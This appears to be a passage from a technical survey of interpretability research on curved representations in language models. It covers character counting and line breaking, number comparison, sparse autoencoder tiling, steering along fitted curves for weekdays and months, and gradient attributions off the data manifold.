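Near the end of the network, Haiku has to combine the number of characters left with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues averaged hidden states for each value of both quantities from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and each set curves only moderately.

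If r characters are left and the next word needs n, the line should break when n is greater than r. With r along one axis and n along another, the boundary between breaking and continuing is the straight line n = r. A flat boundary fitted to the averages also works fairly well on real text. Given one position where the next token is a line break and one where it is not, it ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word.

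### Interventions and visual illusions

Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by changing hidden states. When they set the six count dimensions to zero in one early layer, predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the average state for a count of 42 with the average for other counts, in three neighbouring layers and at the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Changing the two dimensions that represent the number of characters left had the same effect.

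Gurnee and colleagues also used the account to find prompts that mislead the model. Some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that record changes to source code. When they put "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, these heads attended partly to "@@", and Haiku no longer predicted the line break. They call this a visual illusion. It also occurs when the model is asked directly which of two texts is shorter.

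To see how specific the effect is, the researchers inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same places. Most pairs moderately lowered the probability of a line break from its original 0.79, but a line break remained the top prediction. A few pairs, mostly related to code, such as ">>" and "}}", disrupted the prediction badly. Pairs that drew more attention away from the line breaks tended to have a larger effect.

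This is a case of prompt sensitivity in which a meaningless change to the text alters the answer by drawing attention to the wrong token. The explanation doesn't require an irregular token embedding or chaotic dynamics. But the evidence from the 180 pairs is correlational. A stronger test would leave "@@" in the prompt and force the heads to attend where they did originally. If misplaced attention is the cause, the model should predict the line break again.

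### Reproductions in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so others have looked for the curve in open models. The broadest attempt is T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which used 1,000 web documents wrapped to 150 characters.

| Model | Correct line breaks | Variance in the count explained by a linear function | Layer | Variance of the averages in three dimensions |
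|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 36% | 6 | 79% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 72% | 6 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 85% | 5 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 87% | 11 | 94% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (all sizes) | 49% | 18 | 98% |

The averages form a smooth curve much like Haiku's in every model except GPT-2. The largest GPT-2 breaks lines far less accurately than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size does not explain the difference, and T-Tech suspects that the training data does. Gemma-3 models break lines well, although the count is hard to read from Gemma-3-4B with a linear function. None of the models has its clearest signal in the first two layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found it in Haiku.

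T-Tech describes the curve as a helix that completes a turn about every 155 characters in the stronger models. Because the lines are 150 characters long, the observed part covers just under one turn, too little to distinguish a helix from a bent arc. T-Tech notes that the period matches the line length. Repeating the measurement with 100-character lines would show whether the period comes from the model or the text. The study shows that the curve exists, but because it did not change any hidden states, it cannot show that the models use the curve.

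In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) removed the three main dimensions of the count averages in Llama-3.1-8B, which sharply increased the model's errors. Removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. They then trained small additions to the model's weights in two ways. One rewarded correct line breaks, while the other rewarded only hidden states that lay close to a perfect helix, regardless of the output.

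| Version of the model | Average error in characters | Variance captured by a perfect helix |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 69% |
| Trained on line breaks | 4.6 | 73% |
| Trained on the helix | 7.3 | 93% |
| Original, with helix coordinates copied from either trained version | 12.9 | – |

Training on the helix nearly halved the error, which is good evidence that the helix is connected to the task. But the version with the fewest errors has a helix hardly neater than the original model's, and copying the neater coordinates into the original model barely helped. Todd and colleagues found the same in a task about adding months, where copying the improved coordinates raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Most of the benefit of training must therefore come from changes outside the coordinates it targeted. The dimensions that contain the curve matter for Llama's counting, but how closely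 the hidden states follow the ideal shape explains little of how accurately the model counts.

The rotation step also appears in an open model. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words and found three attention heads in one layer that respond more strongly as the sentence nears its target length. They then gave the model prompts containing several random strings of equal length. In the same heads, the keys for string lengths and the queries for current positions lie on two similar curves, which line up where the position equals the expected length. When they replaced the hidden states at the ends of the earlier strings with those for shorter strings, the model predicted that the next string would end earlier too. This confirms where Llama stores the length,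 but it does not test the curve's role, because they replaced whole hidden states.

### Which of two numbers is larger?

Hindupur and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers and 3,584-dimensional hidden states. They gave it one worked example and then a prompt such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". The model answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

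To map the hidden states, they used 1,000 random pairs of numbers, each in both orders. Qwen reads and writes numbers digit by digit, so they chose pairs with different first digits so that the first digit of the answer identifies the number the model picked. In a projection of the states at layer 13, the numbers lie along a curve.

They tested what the model uses with interchange interventions, which transfer part of a hidden state from one run to another. Suppose one run compares 99 with 61 and another compares 12 with 61. Let h* be a hidden state from the first run, h the corresponding state from the second, and u a direction of length 1. The intervention continues the second run with

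h′ = h + (u · (h* − h)) u

This sets the state's component along u to its value from the first run and leaves the other 3,583 dimensions unchanged. If the answer changes, the component along u is enough to change it.

The answer changes from 61 to 12, rather than to 99, because the intervention transfers the information that the first number is larger. The model then outputs whatever number is in that position. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the answer changes this way. Hindupur and colleagues measured it on 400 examples they had not used to find the directions.

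They used three directions. The direction u encodes the first number at its own position. An attention head in layer 14 copies this information to the position of the second number, where it appears along a direction v₁. The second number is already there, along v₂. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.08, and together they span a plane that contains both numbers:

x = f₁(y₁) v₁ + f₂(y₂) v₂

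Here y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, and f₁ and f₂ are functions that generally increase with them. A straight line in this plane separates pairs whose first number is larger from pairs whose second number is larger. When the researchers moved the state around the plane, the model's choice changed at a boundary roughly parallel to that line.

| What they transferred | Accuracy when the first number differs | Accuracy when the second number differs |
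|---|---|---|
| Whole state at the first number, layer 13 | 0.07 | – |
| u only | 0.94 | – |
| Whole state at the second number, layer 13 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| v₂ only | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| v₁ only | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| The plane of v₁ and v₂, layer 14 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Whole state at the second number, layer 14 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

At layer 14, the plane works almost as well as the whole state, although it has only two of the state's 3,584 dimensions. This is the best evidence that straight directions are enough for the comparison.

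Transferring a single direction can work better than transferring the whole state. When the second number differed, transferring the whole layer-13 state nearly always changed the first digit of the answer, but gave the right complete number in only 11.5% of cases. In one case the model wrote 30 instead of 33, apparently because the transferred state came from 70 and included its last digit. Transferring only v₂ gave the right complete number in 78.5% of cases, so this direction carries the size of the number without its digits.

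The result for u is harder to interpret. Transferring the whole state at the first number also transfers its component along u, yet this succeeded in only 7% of cases, so something else in the state must have blocked the effect. Hindupur and colleagues found u by searching for a direction that changes the answer, and they acknowledge that such a search can find a shortcut the model does not normally use. A second search found nearly the same direction, but this only shows that the search is repeatable. The evidence for v₂ is safer because v₂ is the direction in which the layer-13 states at the second number vary most.

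### Local and global comparisons

Qwen compares the numbers in two steps, although a straight boundary in the plane would allow it to do so in one. Neurons in the feed-forward part of layer 14 respond only in some regions of the plane. Some compare the two numbers within a limited range, and others indicate which range the numbers are in. Neurons in layer 15 combine these signals and respond positively whenever the second number is larger and negatively whenever it is smaller.

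Hindupur and colleagues identified 12 important neurons, six in each layer, out of nearly 38,000. Holding these 12 at their original values made transferring the plane much less effective. The layer-15 neurons write the result along a single direction. Transferring this direction changed the answer in every case where the first number differed and in 65.5% of cases where the second did.

The two-step process may compensate for the uneven spacing of numbers. Hindupur and colleagues fit a logarithm to the values along each direction, and on a logarithmic scale 90 and 99 are as close together as 10 and 11. A neuron that responds only to large numbers could be more sensitive to small differences between them.

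With three numbers, the model still represents each one along its own direction and stores at each position whether the number there is the largest so far. The evidence here is weaker because transferring directions rarely changed the final answer, so the researchers measured shifts in the scores of the possible answers instead.

Their experiments show that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, but not that the model needs them. Hindupur and colleagues note that the model may have other ways to reach the same result.

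### A helix contains a straight line

Suppose a model places each number on a helix that completes one turn every ten numbers. The angle gives the last digit, and the height gives the number's size. To decide whether 52 is larger than 37, the model needs only the height, which varies along a straight direction. To find the last digit of a sum, it could use only the angle. A projection shows the same helix in both cases, so a visible curve does not show that the model computes with it.

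Removing the whole subspace does not settle the question either, because it removes both the angle and the height. Replacing one average with another, as Gurnee and colleagues did, has the same problem, since the new state is at the right point on the curve and also has the right value along every straight direction. These interventions show that the six dimensions carry the count, but not which feature of them the model uses.

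The evidence that Haiku uses the curve comes from its attention heads, whose scores rise and then fall as the count increases. A dot product of two numbers on a line cannot do this. An interchange intervention could add evidence by transferring only the one direction that best predicts the count, then only the other five dimensions, to see which change moves the line break.

The two studies are also more compatible than their titles suggest, because the tasks require different computations. To find the larger of two numbers, a model needs only the sign of their difference, which a flat boundary can provide. To detect that about five characters are left, an attention head needs a score that peaks at a particular difference, which requires at least two dimensions. The last step of line-breaking, determining whether the next word fits, also compares two numbers, and there Haiku too has two nearly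 perpendicular representations and a flat boundary.

Even where the model does use the curve, the explanation does not depend much on its smoothness. Counts are whole numbers, and the attention scores depend only on the dot products between count vectors and width vectors. The heads would work the same way if each count had exactly one vector, with nothing between these vectors. In practice the hidden states for neighbouring counts overlap, since classifiers trained to read the count are typically off by about five characters. Claim (d) conveniently summarises how the dot products vary with the difference between two counts, but most of the explanation would still hold if the points did not lie on a manifold in the strict sense.

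### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

Gurnee and colleagues did not find the curve by looking for one. They started from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into simpler parts. A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state as

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The directions d are the same for every input, and the strengths z are never negative. Training reduces the error of the approximation and penalises strengths above zero, so only a few directions are active for any one input. Researchers call each direction a feature and usually try to describe it in words. This form matches the linear representation hypothesis, under which each concept has its own direction.

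*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes several ways in which sparse autoencoder features can represent a curve. An example of capture is a circle some distance from the origin, represented by three features whose directions surround it. All three are always active, and their strengths vary smoothly to reproduce every point exactly. In shattering, many features each cover a short stretch of the curve and hardly overlap. If the circle is centred on the origin and only one feature is active at a time, 8 evenly spaced features leave an error of up to 38% of the radius, and 24 leave up to 13%. In dilution, many features overlap and no small group accounts for the curve.

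Haiku's character count is an example of tiling. Ten features cover the range of counts, for example one for counts from about 35 to 55 and another for about 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active, and together they reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks.

In the concept-manifold paper, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and looked at concepts such as years, colours and temperatures. None captured the curves compactly. The approximation kept improving well after there were more features than dimensions containing the curve, which indicates dilution. Among the features for years, some responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others indicated the decade.

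The paper also gives a condition under which an ideal sparse decomposition would capture a curve. If the curve spans k dimensions, the cosine between any two features must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.09 for six dimensions. Fine tiling breaks this condition. With 24 features around a circle, neighbours are 15 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.97.

### What capture and tiling do to an explanation

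When an autoencoder captures a curve, the explanation is short, but each feature means little by itself. Like map coordinates, the features indicate the concept's value only as a group.

When features tile a curve, each seems to have its own meaning, so an explanation of line-breaking lists features for different ranges of the count, features for different widths and many connections between them. Gurnee and colleagues consider this description true but needlessly complicated, and call the extra length a "complexity tax". A single operation, rotating one curve against another, replaces all those connections. But the researchers found the curve only because they knew which quantity to measure, and they regard their result as an existence proof rather than a general method.

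Tiling also makes features easy to misunderstand. T-Tech found features in open models that respond most at a particular position in the line, and automatically generated descriptions often missed this. Strengthening a single tile is an unreliable way to steer the model because it can push the state off the curve instead of along it.

One remedy is to group the tiles afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of features tends to be active together or to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. Features that capture a curve together tend to be active together, while tiles of the same curve tend to exclude each other. Using these measurements, the method recovered known groups for temperature and colour and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the features' directions did not recover the groups. Bhalla and colleagues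 consider the method a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts make these relationships less clear.

Tiles could also crowd out other concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, note that an autoencoder can keep reducing its error by dividing a common curve more and more finely, and may do so instead of learning rarer concepts. In one of their simulations, an autoencoder with 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts. Whether this happens in real models depends on how common each concept is and on the shapes of the curves, both of which are unknown. Their autoencoders stopped dividing artificial curves early when the points also varied in distance from the origin. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided Haiku's character count in much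 the same way, which suggests that crowding out does not occur there.

Tiling also weakens the common argument that curved representations contradict the linear representation hypothesis. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that a concept on a curve can consist of separate directions, as long as the separate features reproduce the curve. Its test compares a projection of the 3,072-dimensional representations of 366 calendar dates with a projection of the strengths of 12 features. If the same shape appears in both, the projection cannot show whether there is one curved concept or 12 overlapping straight ones.

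## Steering a model along a fitted curve

Weekdays and months repeat in a fixed order, and in several language models the hidden states for them lie roughly on circles. When researchers fitted curves through these states and steered models along the curves, the outputs changed in calendar order. Some conclude that the curve is part of the model's own structure. Whether this follows depends mostly on what lies between the points used to fit the curve.

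### Why weekdays and months form circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for concepts that need more than one direction. They found circles for weekdays and months, and report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them to answer questions such as which day comes five days after Friday. Some models have such a circle but don't compute with it. *Spokes, not a Ring* cites later work by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama adds in base 10 instead.

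In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circles to the training text. How often two months occur together in that text depends, to a good approximation, only on the interval between them. June and July, for example, should occur together about as often as October and November. Karkada and colleagues show that this pattern gives the embeddings the form of sine and cosine waves.

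An invented example for weekdays shows why. Let the association between two days be 3 for a day with itself, 2 for neighbours, 1 for days two apart and 0 for days three apart. In the resulting 7-by-7 table, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are always sine and cosine waves around the week, and a wave with k cycles per week has the eigenvalue

3 + 4 cos(2πk/7) + 2 cos(4πk/7)

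This is 5.05 for one cycle, 0.31 for two and 0.64 for three. If the dot products between the weekday embeddings match the table, the one-cycle waves account for 84% of the variance. The sine and cosine give the two coordinates, so the days lie near a circle in calendar order.

The calculation would produce the same circle in a model with seven isolated states, so it leaves claim (d) open.

### Fitting two curves

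The most detailed study of steering along such a curve is *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the hidden state at the last token after layer 28 of 32. Similar tasks covered months, letters and ages. They then averaged the hidden states over all questions with the same answer. Each weekday is the answer to seven questions, each letter to two and each age to about ten.

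The researchers kept the 64 directions in which the hidden states vary most and fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through the averages. For letters and ages, they supplied the order themselves. For weekdays and months, they sorted the averages by angle in the plane of greatest variation, so the hidden states determined the order, though the researchers chose to make the curve closed.

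Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output consists of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens. These probabilities add up to 1, so their square roots give a point on a sphere of radius 1. The researchers averaged the outputs for each answer and fitted a spline through these averages on the sphere. The probability that the model doesn't assign to the answer falls mostly on neighbouring days, so this curve is also a loop in calendar order.

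### Two paths and three metrics

To steer from one average h₀ to another, h₁, they compared two paths, with t running from 0 to 1:

straight line: π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

fitted curve: π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

The function s converts a position along the curve into a point in activation space, and u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two averages. The first formula interpolates between hidden states, and the second interpolates between positions on the curve.

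Wurgaft and colleagues describe steering as a choice of metric, a rule G for measuring length that can vary from point to point. The length of a path is

∫ √(π′(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π′(t)) dt

and one steers along the shortest path. They define three metrics:

flat: G(h) = I

density-based: G(h) = I / (α e^(−E(h)) + β)

pulled back from outputs: G(h) = J(h)ᵀ g J(h) + εI

Here I is the identity matrix, and α, β and ε are positive constants. The energy E is low where hidden states are common, so e^(−E) is proportional to their density. J is the Jacobian of the map from hidden states to outputs, and g measures distances between outputs.

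Under the flat metric, the shortest path is a straight line. The density-based metric lengthens paths through empty regions. With α = 1 and β = 0.01, it leaves a step's length about the same where e^(−E) is 1 and multiplies it by ten where e^(−E) is 0. If hidden states are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the path halfway round has a length of about 3.1, while the path straight across the empty middle has a length of about 20. The third metric measures how much the output changes along the path.

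The density-based metric favours the curve only if hidden states fill it. If they instead form seven small clumps, one for each day, the arcs between clumps are as empty as the middle of the circle. A straight line from Monday to Thursday is 1.95 long, while three hops through Tuesday and Wednesday total 2.60, so the metric favours the straight line. In their language-model experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues follow the spline directly, so they assume that it coincides with the densest route.

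### What the numbers establish

The table gives their results for the four tasks.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with distance along the output curve: distance along the fitted curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with distance along the output curve: straight-line distance | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Deviation from the output curve: steering along the fitted curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
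| Deviation from the output curve: steering in a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Reverse test: fit of the recovered path to the fitted curve | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Reverse test: fit of a straight line to the fitted curve | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The correlations for letters and ages are weak evidence of a shared shape. If the averages for the 91 ages were scattered at random in 64 dimensions, all straight-line distances between them would be about equal, but the distance along a spline through them in numerical order would grow with the number of ages in between. If the outputs for successive ages were also about equally far apart, the distances along the two curves would correlate almost perfectly, even though the averages were placed at random. The results for weekdays and months are more informative because their order came from the hidden states.

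For the deviation, Wurgaft and colleagues took 50 points along each path and compared the model's output p at each with the nearest point q on the output curve. They added up the values of

−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

Steering along the curve reduced the total by a factor of 2.8 on average. Steering in a straight line often made probability jump between non-adjacent days, and near the middle of some paths, unrelated tokens received more probability than any single value of the concept.

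After dividing the totals by 50, we can work out a typical value for the expression inside the logarithm, which is 1 when two outputs are identical. For weekdays, this value was about 0.99 on the curve and 0.98 on the straight line, so both methods stayed close to the output curve for most of the way. For ages, it was about 0.90 on the curve and 0.76 on the straight line.

This measure cannot distinguish a gradual change from a sudden one. Suppose the model gave exactly its average Monday output for the first half of a path and its average Tuesday output for the second half. Both outputs lie on the output curve, so the deviation would be zero even though the model produced no intermediate outputs.

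Straight-line steering replaced all 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, while steering along the curve changed only the 64 chosen directions and kept the rest of the prompt's own state. Some of the advantage of steering along the curve could come from preserving the rest of that state.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, removed this difference when they reran the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the model, with about 21 wordings of each question. Both methods changed the same 64 directions, and their deviations were almost equal. On weekdays, they were 0.1011 for the spline and 0.1014 for the straight line. (These values are not comparable with those in the table.) The spline did slightly better on letters and slightly worse on months and ages. Neither method steered well on weekdays, since a weekday was the most probable token at less than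 5% of the points on either path. Both did better on letters, where a letter was the most probable token at about 80% of the points on both paths, but the spline's deviation was still only 11% lower.

Oozeer and colleagues propose a method that learns its metric from distances between outputs, without being given the order of the values. On months, its deviation was less than half the spline's, but it visited only 50% of the months in between, compared with 82% for the spline. It did worse than the spline on letters and ages. The comparison is again uneven, because this method replaces the whole hidden state. Still, natural outputs are not enough to identify the spline as the route.

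### How much comes from the chosen order

With seven cities instead of seven weekdays, one could average the hidden states for the questions that each city answers, fit a spline through the averages in alphabetical order, and steer along it. The output would probably move through the cities alphabetically, because the path passes through a state that produces each city in turn, but nobody would conclude from this that the model contains an alphabetical curve of cities.

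The weekday experiment is better supported, because the weekdays' averages form a loop in calendar order. But the ordered outputs are not further evidence for the curve. Between neighbouring days on a circle, the arc and the straight line are never more than 10% of the radius apart, so most of the spline's advantage on longer paths probably comes from passing close to the averages for the days in between. A useful control would be to steer along straight segments that join the averages in order. If the segments worked as well as the spline, steering would depend on an ordered list of states and not on a smooth curve.

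The same problem affects the reverse test. Wurgaft and colleagues picked a path along the output curve and searched for hidden states that would produce it, starting from a straight line and varying 32 of the 64 directions. The recovered paths bent towards the fitted curve. But a path from Monday to Thursday had to include states that produce the Tuesday and Wednesday outputs, and the averages for those days are close to such states. A stricter test would use only neighbouring values, with no average between them.

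The measure of fit can also overstate how closely the two paths match, because it compares them only in the directions that the spline uses and leaves out movement in any others. Even so, the fit for ages was only 0.47, which means that squared distances from the spline amounted to 53% of the recovered path's variance.

### Grids and a simulated car

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested surfaces. They assigned unrelated words such as "film" and "rain" to the points of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words, in which each word neighbours the previous one on the grid. Earlier work had shown that a model's hidden states come to reflect such a grid. They fitted a smooth sheet through the average hidden state for each word, using the true grid coordinates. Distances along this sheet had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the corresponding sheet of outputs, compared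 with 0.90 for straight-line distances. On a 9-by-9 cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81.

Steering along one side of the grid barely changed the position along the other. The grid exists only in the prompt, so the training data cannot have supplied this arrangement of words. But the grid has no positions between its 25 words, so the experiment has the same gap as the weekday experiment.

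The last experiment used a concept that is actually continuous, the position of a car. The researchers trained a small network to predict video frames from Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must build up momentum to escape a valley. They fitted a curve through the average state of the network's image encoder at each car position. When they steered along this curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill in the predicted frames, whereas steering in a straight line made it blur and then jump. Here the points on the curve between the averages correspond to positions the car can occupy, and the predicted frames confirm that the network represents them as such.

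The accompanying numbers are less useful. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.996, compared with 0.06 for straight lines, and the reverse test recovered the curve almost perfectly. But Wurgaft and colleagues computed the "output" in these calculations from the distances between the encoder's state and the fitted states for each position, rather than using a predicted frame. Matching outputs therefore forces the state back towards the curve.

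### Between Monday and Tuesday

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested whether the states between weekdays mean anything. Using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train," they moved the state of the weekday token at constant speed around a fitted ring in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 2, the output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. At layer 28, it changed smoothly.

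They found the same contrast with the arithmetic questions of Wurgaft and colleagues, who steered only at layer 28. Few layers remain after that point to amplify or suppress differences, so a gradual change in the hidden state produces a gradual change in the scores. The smooth outputs may therefore reflect the choice of layer more than the meaning of the states.

Derivatives gave similar results. A small step along the ring at layer 2 affected later layers 3.7 times as much at points between weekdays as at the weekdays themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral-7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. States that a model normally produces tend to lie where small changes have little effect, but Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody knows how reliably low sensitivity identifies such states.

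Later layers could produce a staircase by rounding a continuous quantity to the nearest day, so a staircase does not prove that the states in between are meaningless. Gupta and colleagues therefore looked for inputs that would produce these in-between states. They tried times of day because Engels and colleagues had reported that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time. Clock times shifted the hidden states towards the previous or next day, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

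Another experiment used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the state halfway to the next or previous day along the ring changed the predicted time by about a minute. A step of the same length off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours.

Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not fill the gaps between days either. Greater uncertainty moved the hidden states towards the centre of the ring. When the two days were two or three apart, the states formed two groups, one in line with each day. The average of two such groups can lie between the days even when hardly any individual state does.

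These results favour seven separate states arranged in a circle. But weekdays are discrete, so they may be an especially unfavourable case for a continuous curve, as Gupta and colleagues point out.

### What averaging removes

Averaging over prompts removes the differences that make up prompt sensitivity. Wurgaft and colleagues used one template per task, so their curves contain no variation in wording. They then averaged over different questions with the same answer.

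In one experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, they grouped the weekday questions by the size of the number to be added: 1–5, 6–10, 11–15 or 16–20. Each group formed its own circle, and together the circles formed a curved cylinder, with more uncertain outputs for larger numbers. Using a single average for each day would hide this structure by collapsing the cylinder into one loop.

The steering removes variation too. It gives every prompt the same values in the 64 chosen directions, whatever the prompt's own values were. The researchers then plot the average output over 16 prompts. If each prompt switched abruptly from Monday to Tuesday at a different point, the averaged plot would still show a gradual change. (They calculated the deviations in the table separately for each prompt, so these do not have this problem.)

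Gupta and colleagues measured how much of the variation between contexts lies along the ring. They used nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday. Hidden states for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, which is large compared with the distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. To find the cause, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six weekdays. The context shifted all seven states together. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter to 0.23, so the shift accounted for about seven eighths of the variance.

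If rewording a prompt acts like these changes of context, it mostly moves the whole ring and hardly changes the position along it. A curve through averages would then leave out most of rewording's effect on the hidden state.

Oozeer and colleagues compared results across different wordings. In a two-dimensional map they trained on the hidden states, weekdays and months each formed a loop for every wording, though the months loop rotated slightly between wordings. In their plots, the steering paths were less stable than the loops, and both spline and straight-line paths varied considerably between wordings. For the spline from January to July, the variation grew along the curve.

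The cause is unclear. They attribute the variation to the part of each prompt's state that steering leaves unchanged, but in their formula that part is the same at every point of a path, so it cannot explain why the variation grows. Fitting a separate spline for each wording and comparing the splines would test stability more clearly.

### Concepts with values in between

The case for a curve is stronger when the concept varies continuously. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution. When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the hidden states lay along a curve.

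Sarfati and colleagues then steered the final layer from a mean of 300 towards 700. Halfway along the straight line, the predicted mean was about 500, but the spread was far too large. An equal mixture of the distributions for 300 and 700 would behave similarly, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224. Steering along a spline kept the spread much closer to 100.

Any mean between 300 and 700 is a possible input, so the states between the averages have a clear meaning. Sarfati and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise each mean, and could approximate the classifier for 350 by interpolating between those for 300 and 400. This kind of evidence is missing for weekdays.

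But the model does not follow this curve when its input changes. When the mean of the list jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 numbers to recover. The model therefore passes through broad distributions between the two states, as straight-line steering does. Which path counts as natural depends on whether one compares it with the model's settled predictions or with those it makes while adapting.

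Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, report a sphere instead of a curve. They gave seven open models 25 prompts, such as "the closest constellation to X is", for each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. For each object, they fitted a linear map from the other objects' hidden states to their positions in the sky, then used it to predict that object's position. The predictions were good in every model but gpt-oss-120b, with typical errors of 12 to 21 degrees in the best layers. Random guesses would typically be 90 degrees off. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the explanation of the month circle to other symmetries and derives this sphere from them.

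Predicting the positions of objects left out of the fit is a better test than passing a spline through every average. But the linear map computes three coordinates, each along a straight direction, and the true positions lie on a sphere by definition, so the sphere is compatible with three linear features. Number comparison can likewise use straight directions even though the numbers lie on a curve. Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not steer the models, so it is also unknown whether the models use the map. When asked for coordinates directly, several of the models place most objects within one degree of their true positions, far more accurately than the map does.

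The map also depends strongly on the prompt. Berdnikov and Liokumovich started with more varied prompts and kept the kind that worked best, which were about what is close to an object in the night sky. With prompts such as "the temperature of X is", the map almost vanished from the top eight directions of variation and was weak even in the top 32.

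## Gradient-based explanations and directions off the manifold

Gradient-based explanations calculate how an output would respond to an infinitesimal change in an input or hidden state, without making the change as steering does. They treat the entries with the largest derivatives as the most important. They take little compute, because one backward pass through the network gives every derivative. But most of the changes they cover would move the input off the data manifold, and the network's behaviour on real data does not determine its response there.

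### What the data determine

For an image classifier, the simplest gradient explanation is the derivative of the predicted class's score with respect to each pixel, usually drawn as a heat map called a saliency map. Input × gradient multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline image, such as a black one, to the input, then multiplies each average by the pixel's difference from the baseline.

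Suppose that every data point lies on the line y = 0, and compare two functions:

f(x, y) = x

g(x, y) = x + 5y

They give the same output for every data point, so no test on the data can tell them apart. Yet the gradient of f is (1, 0), which makes y irrelevant, while the gradient of g is (1, 5), which makes y five times as important as x. The data determine the derivative along the line, the tangent part, which is (1, 0) for both functions. They leave the normal part free, and it is (0, 0) for f and (0, 5) for g. (The Taylor bound on prompt sensitivity uses the length of the whole gradient, so it includes the normal part too.)

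Input × gradient does not show this difference here because y is always 0, but the difference reappears when the data lie on a tilted line such as y = x. The functions x and x + 5(y − x) are equal everywhere on that line. At the point (2, 2) both equal 2, but input × gradient gives the scores (2, 0) for the first and (−8, 10) for the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives the same scores, although its whole path lies on the data line. The data determine the total of 2 but not how it is divided between x and y.

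For the same reason, choosing a better path only partly solves the problem. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) follows a geodesic of an estimated data manifold, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) follows a geodesic in a geometry defined by the model. The first method avoids images that never occur, but the gradients along its path still have components perpendicular to the manifold.

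*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) applies four gradient methods to a similar pair of functions. All four give one input a score of 0 for the first function and 0.20 to 0.25 for the second. The paper counts this as an error, on the principle that models that agree on all the data should get the same explanation. One could reply that the functions are different and the gradient correctly reflects this. The disagreement is about whether an explanation should cover the whole function a network computes or only what the network does on data.

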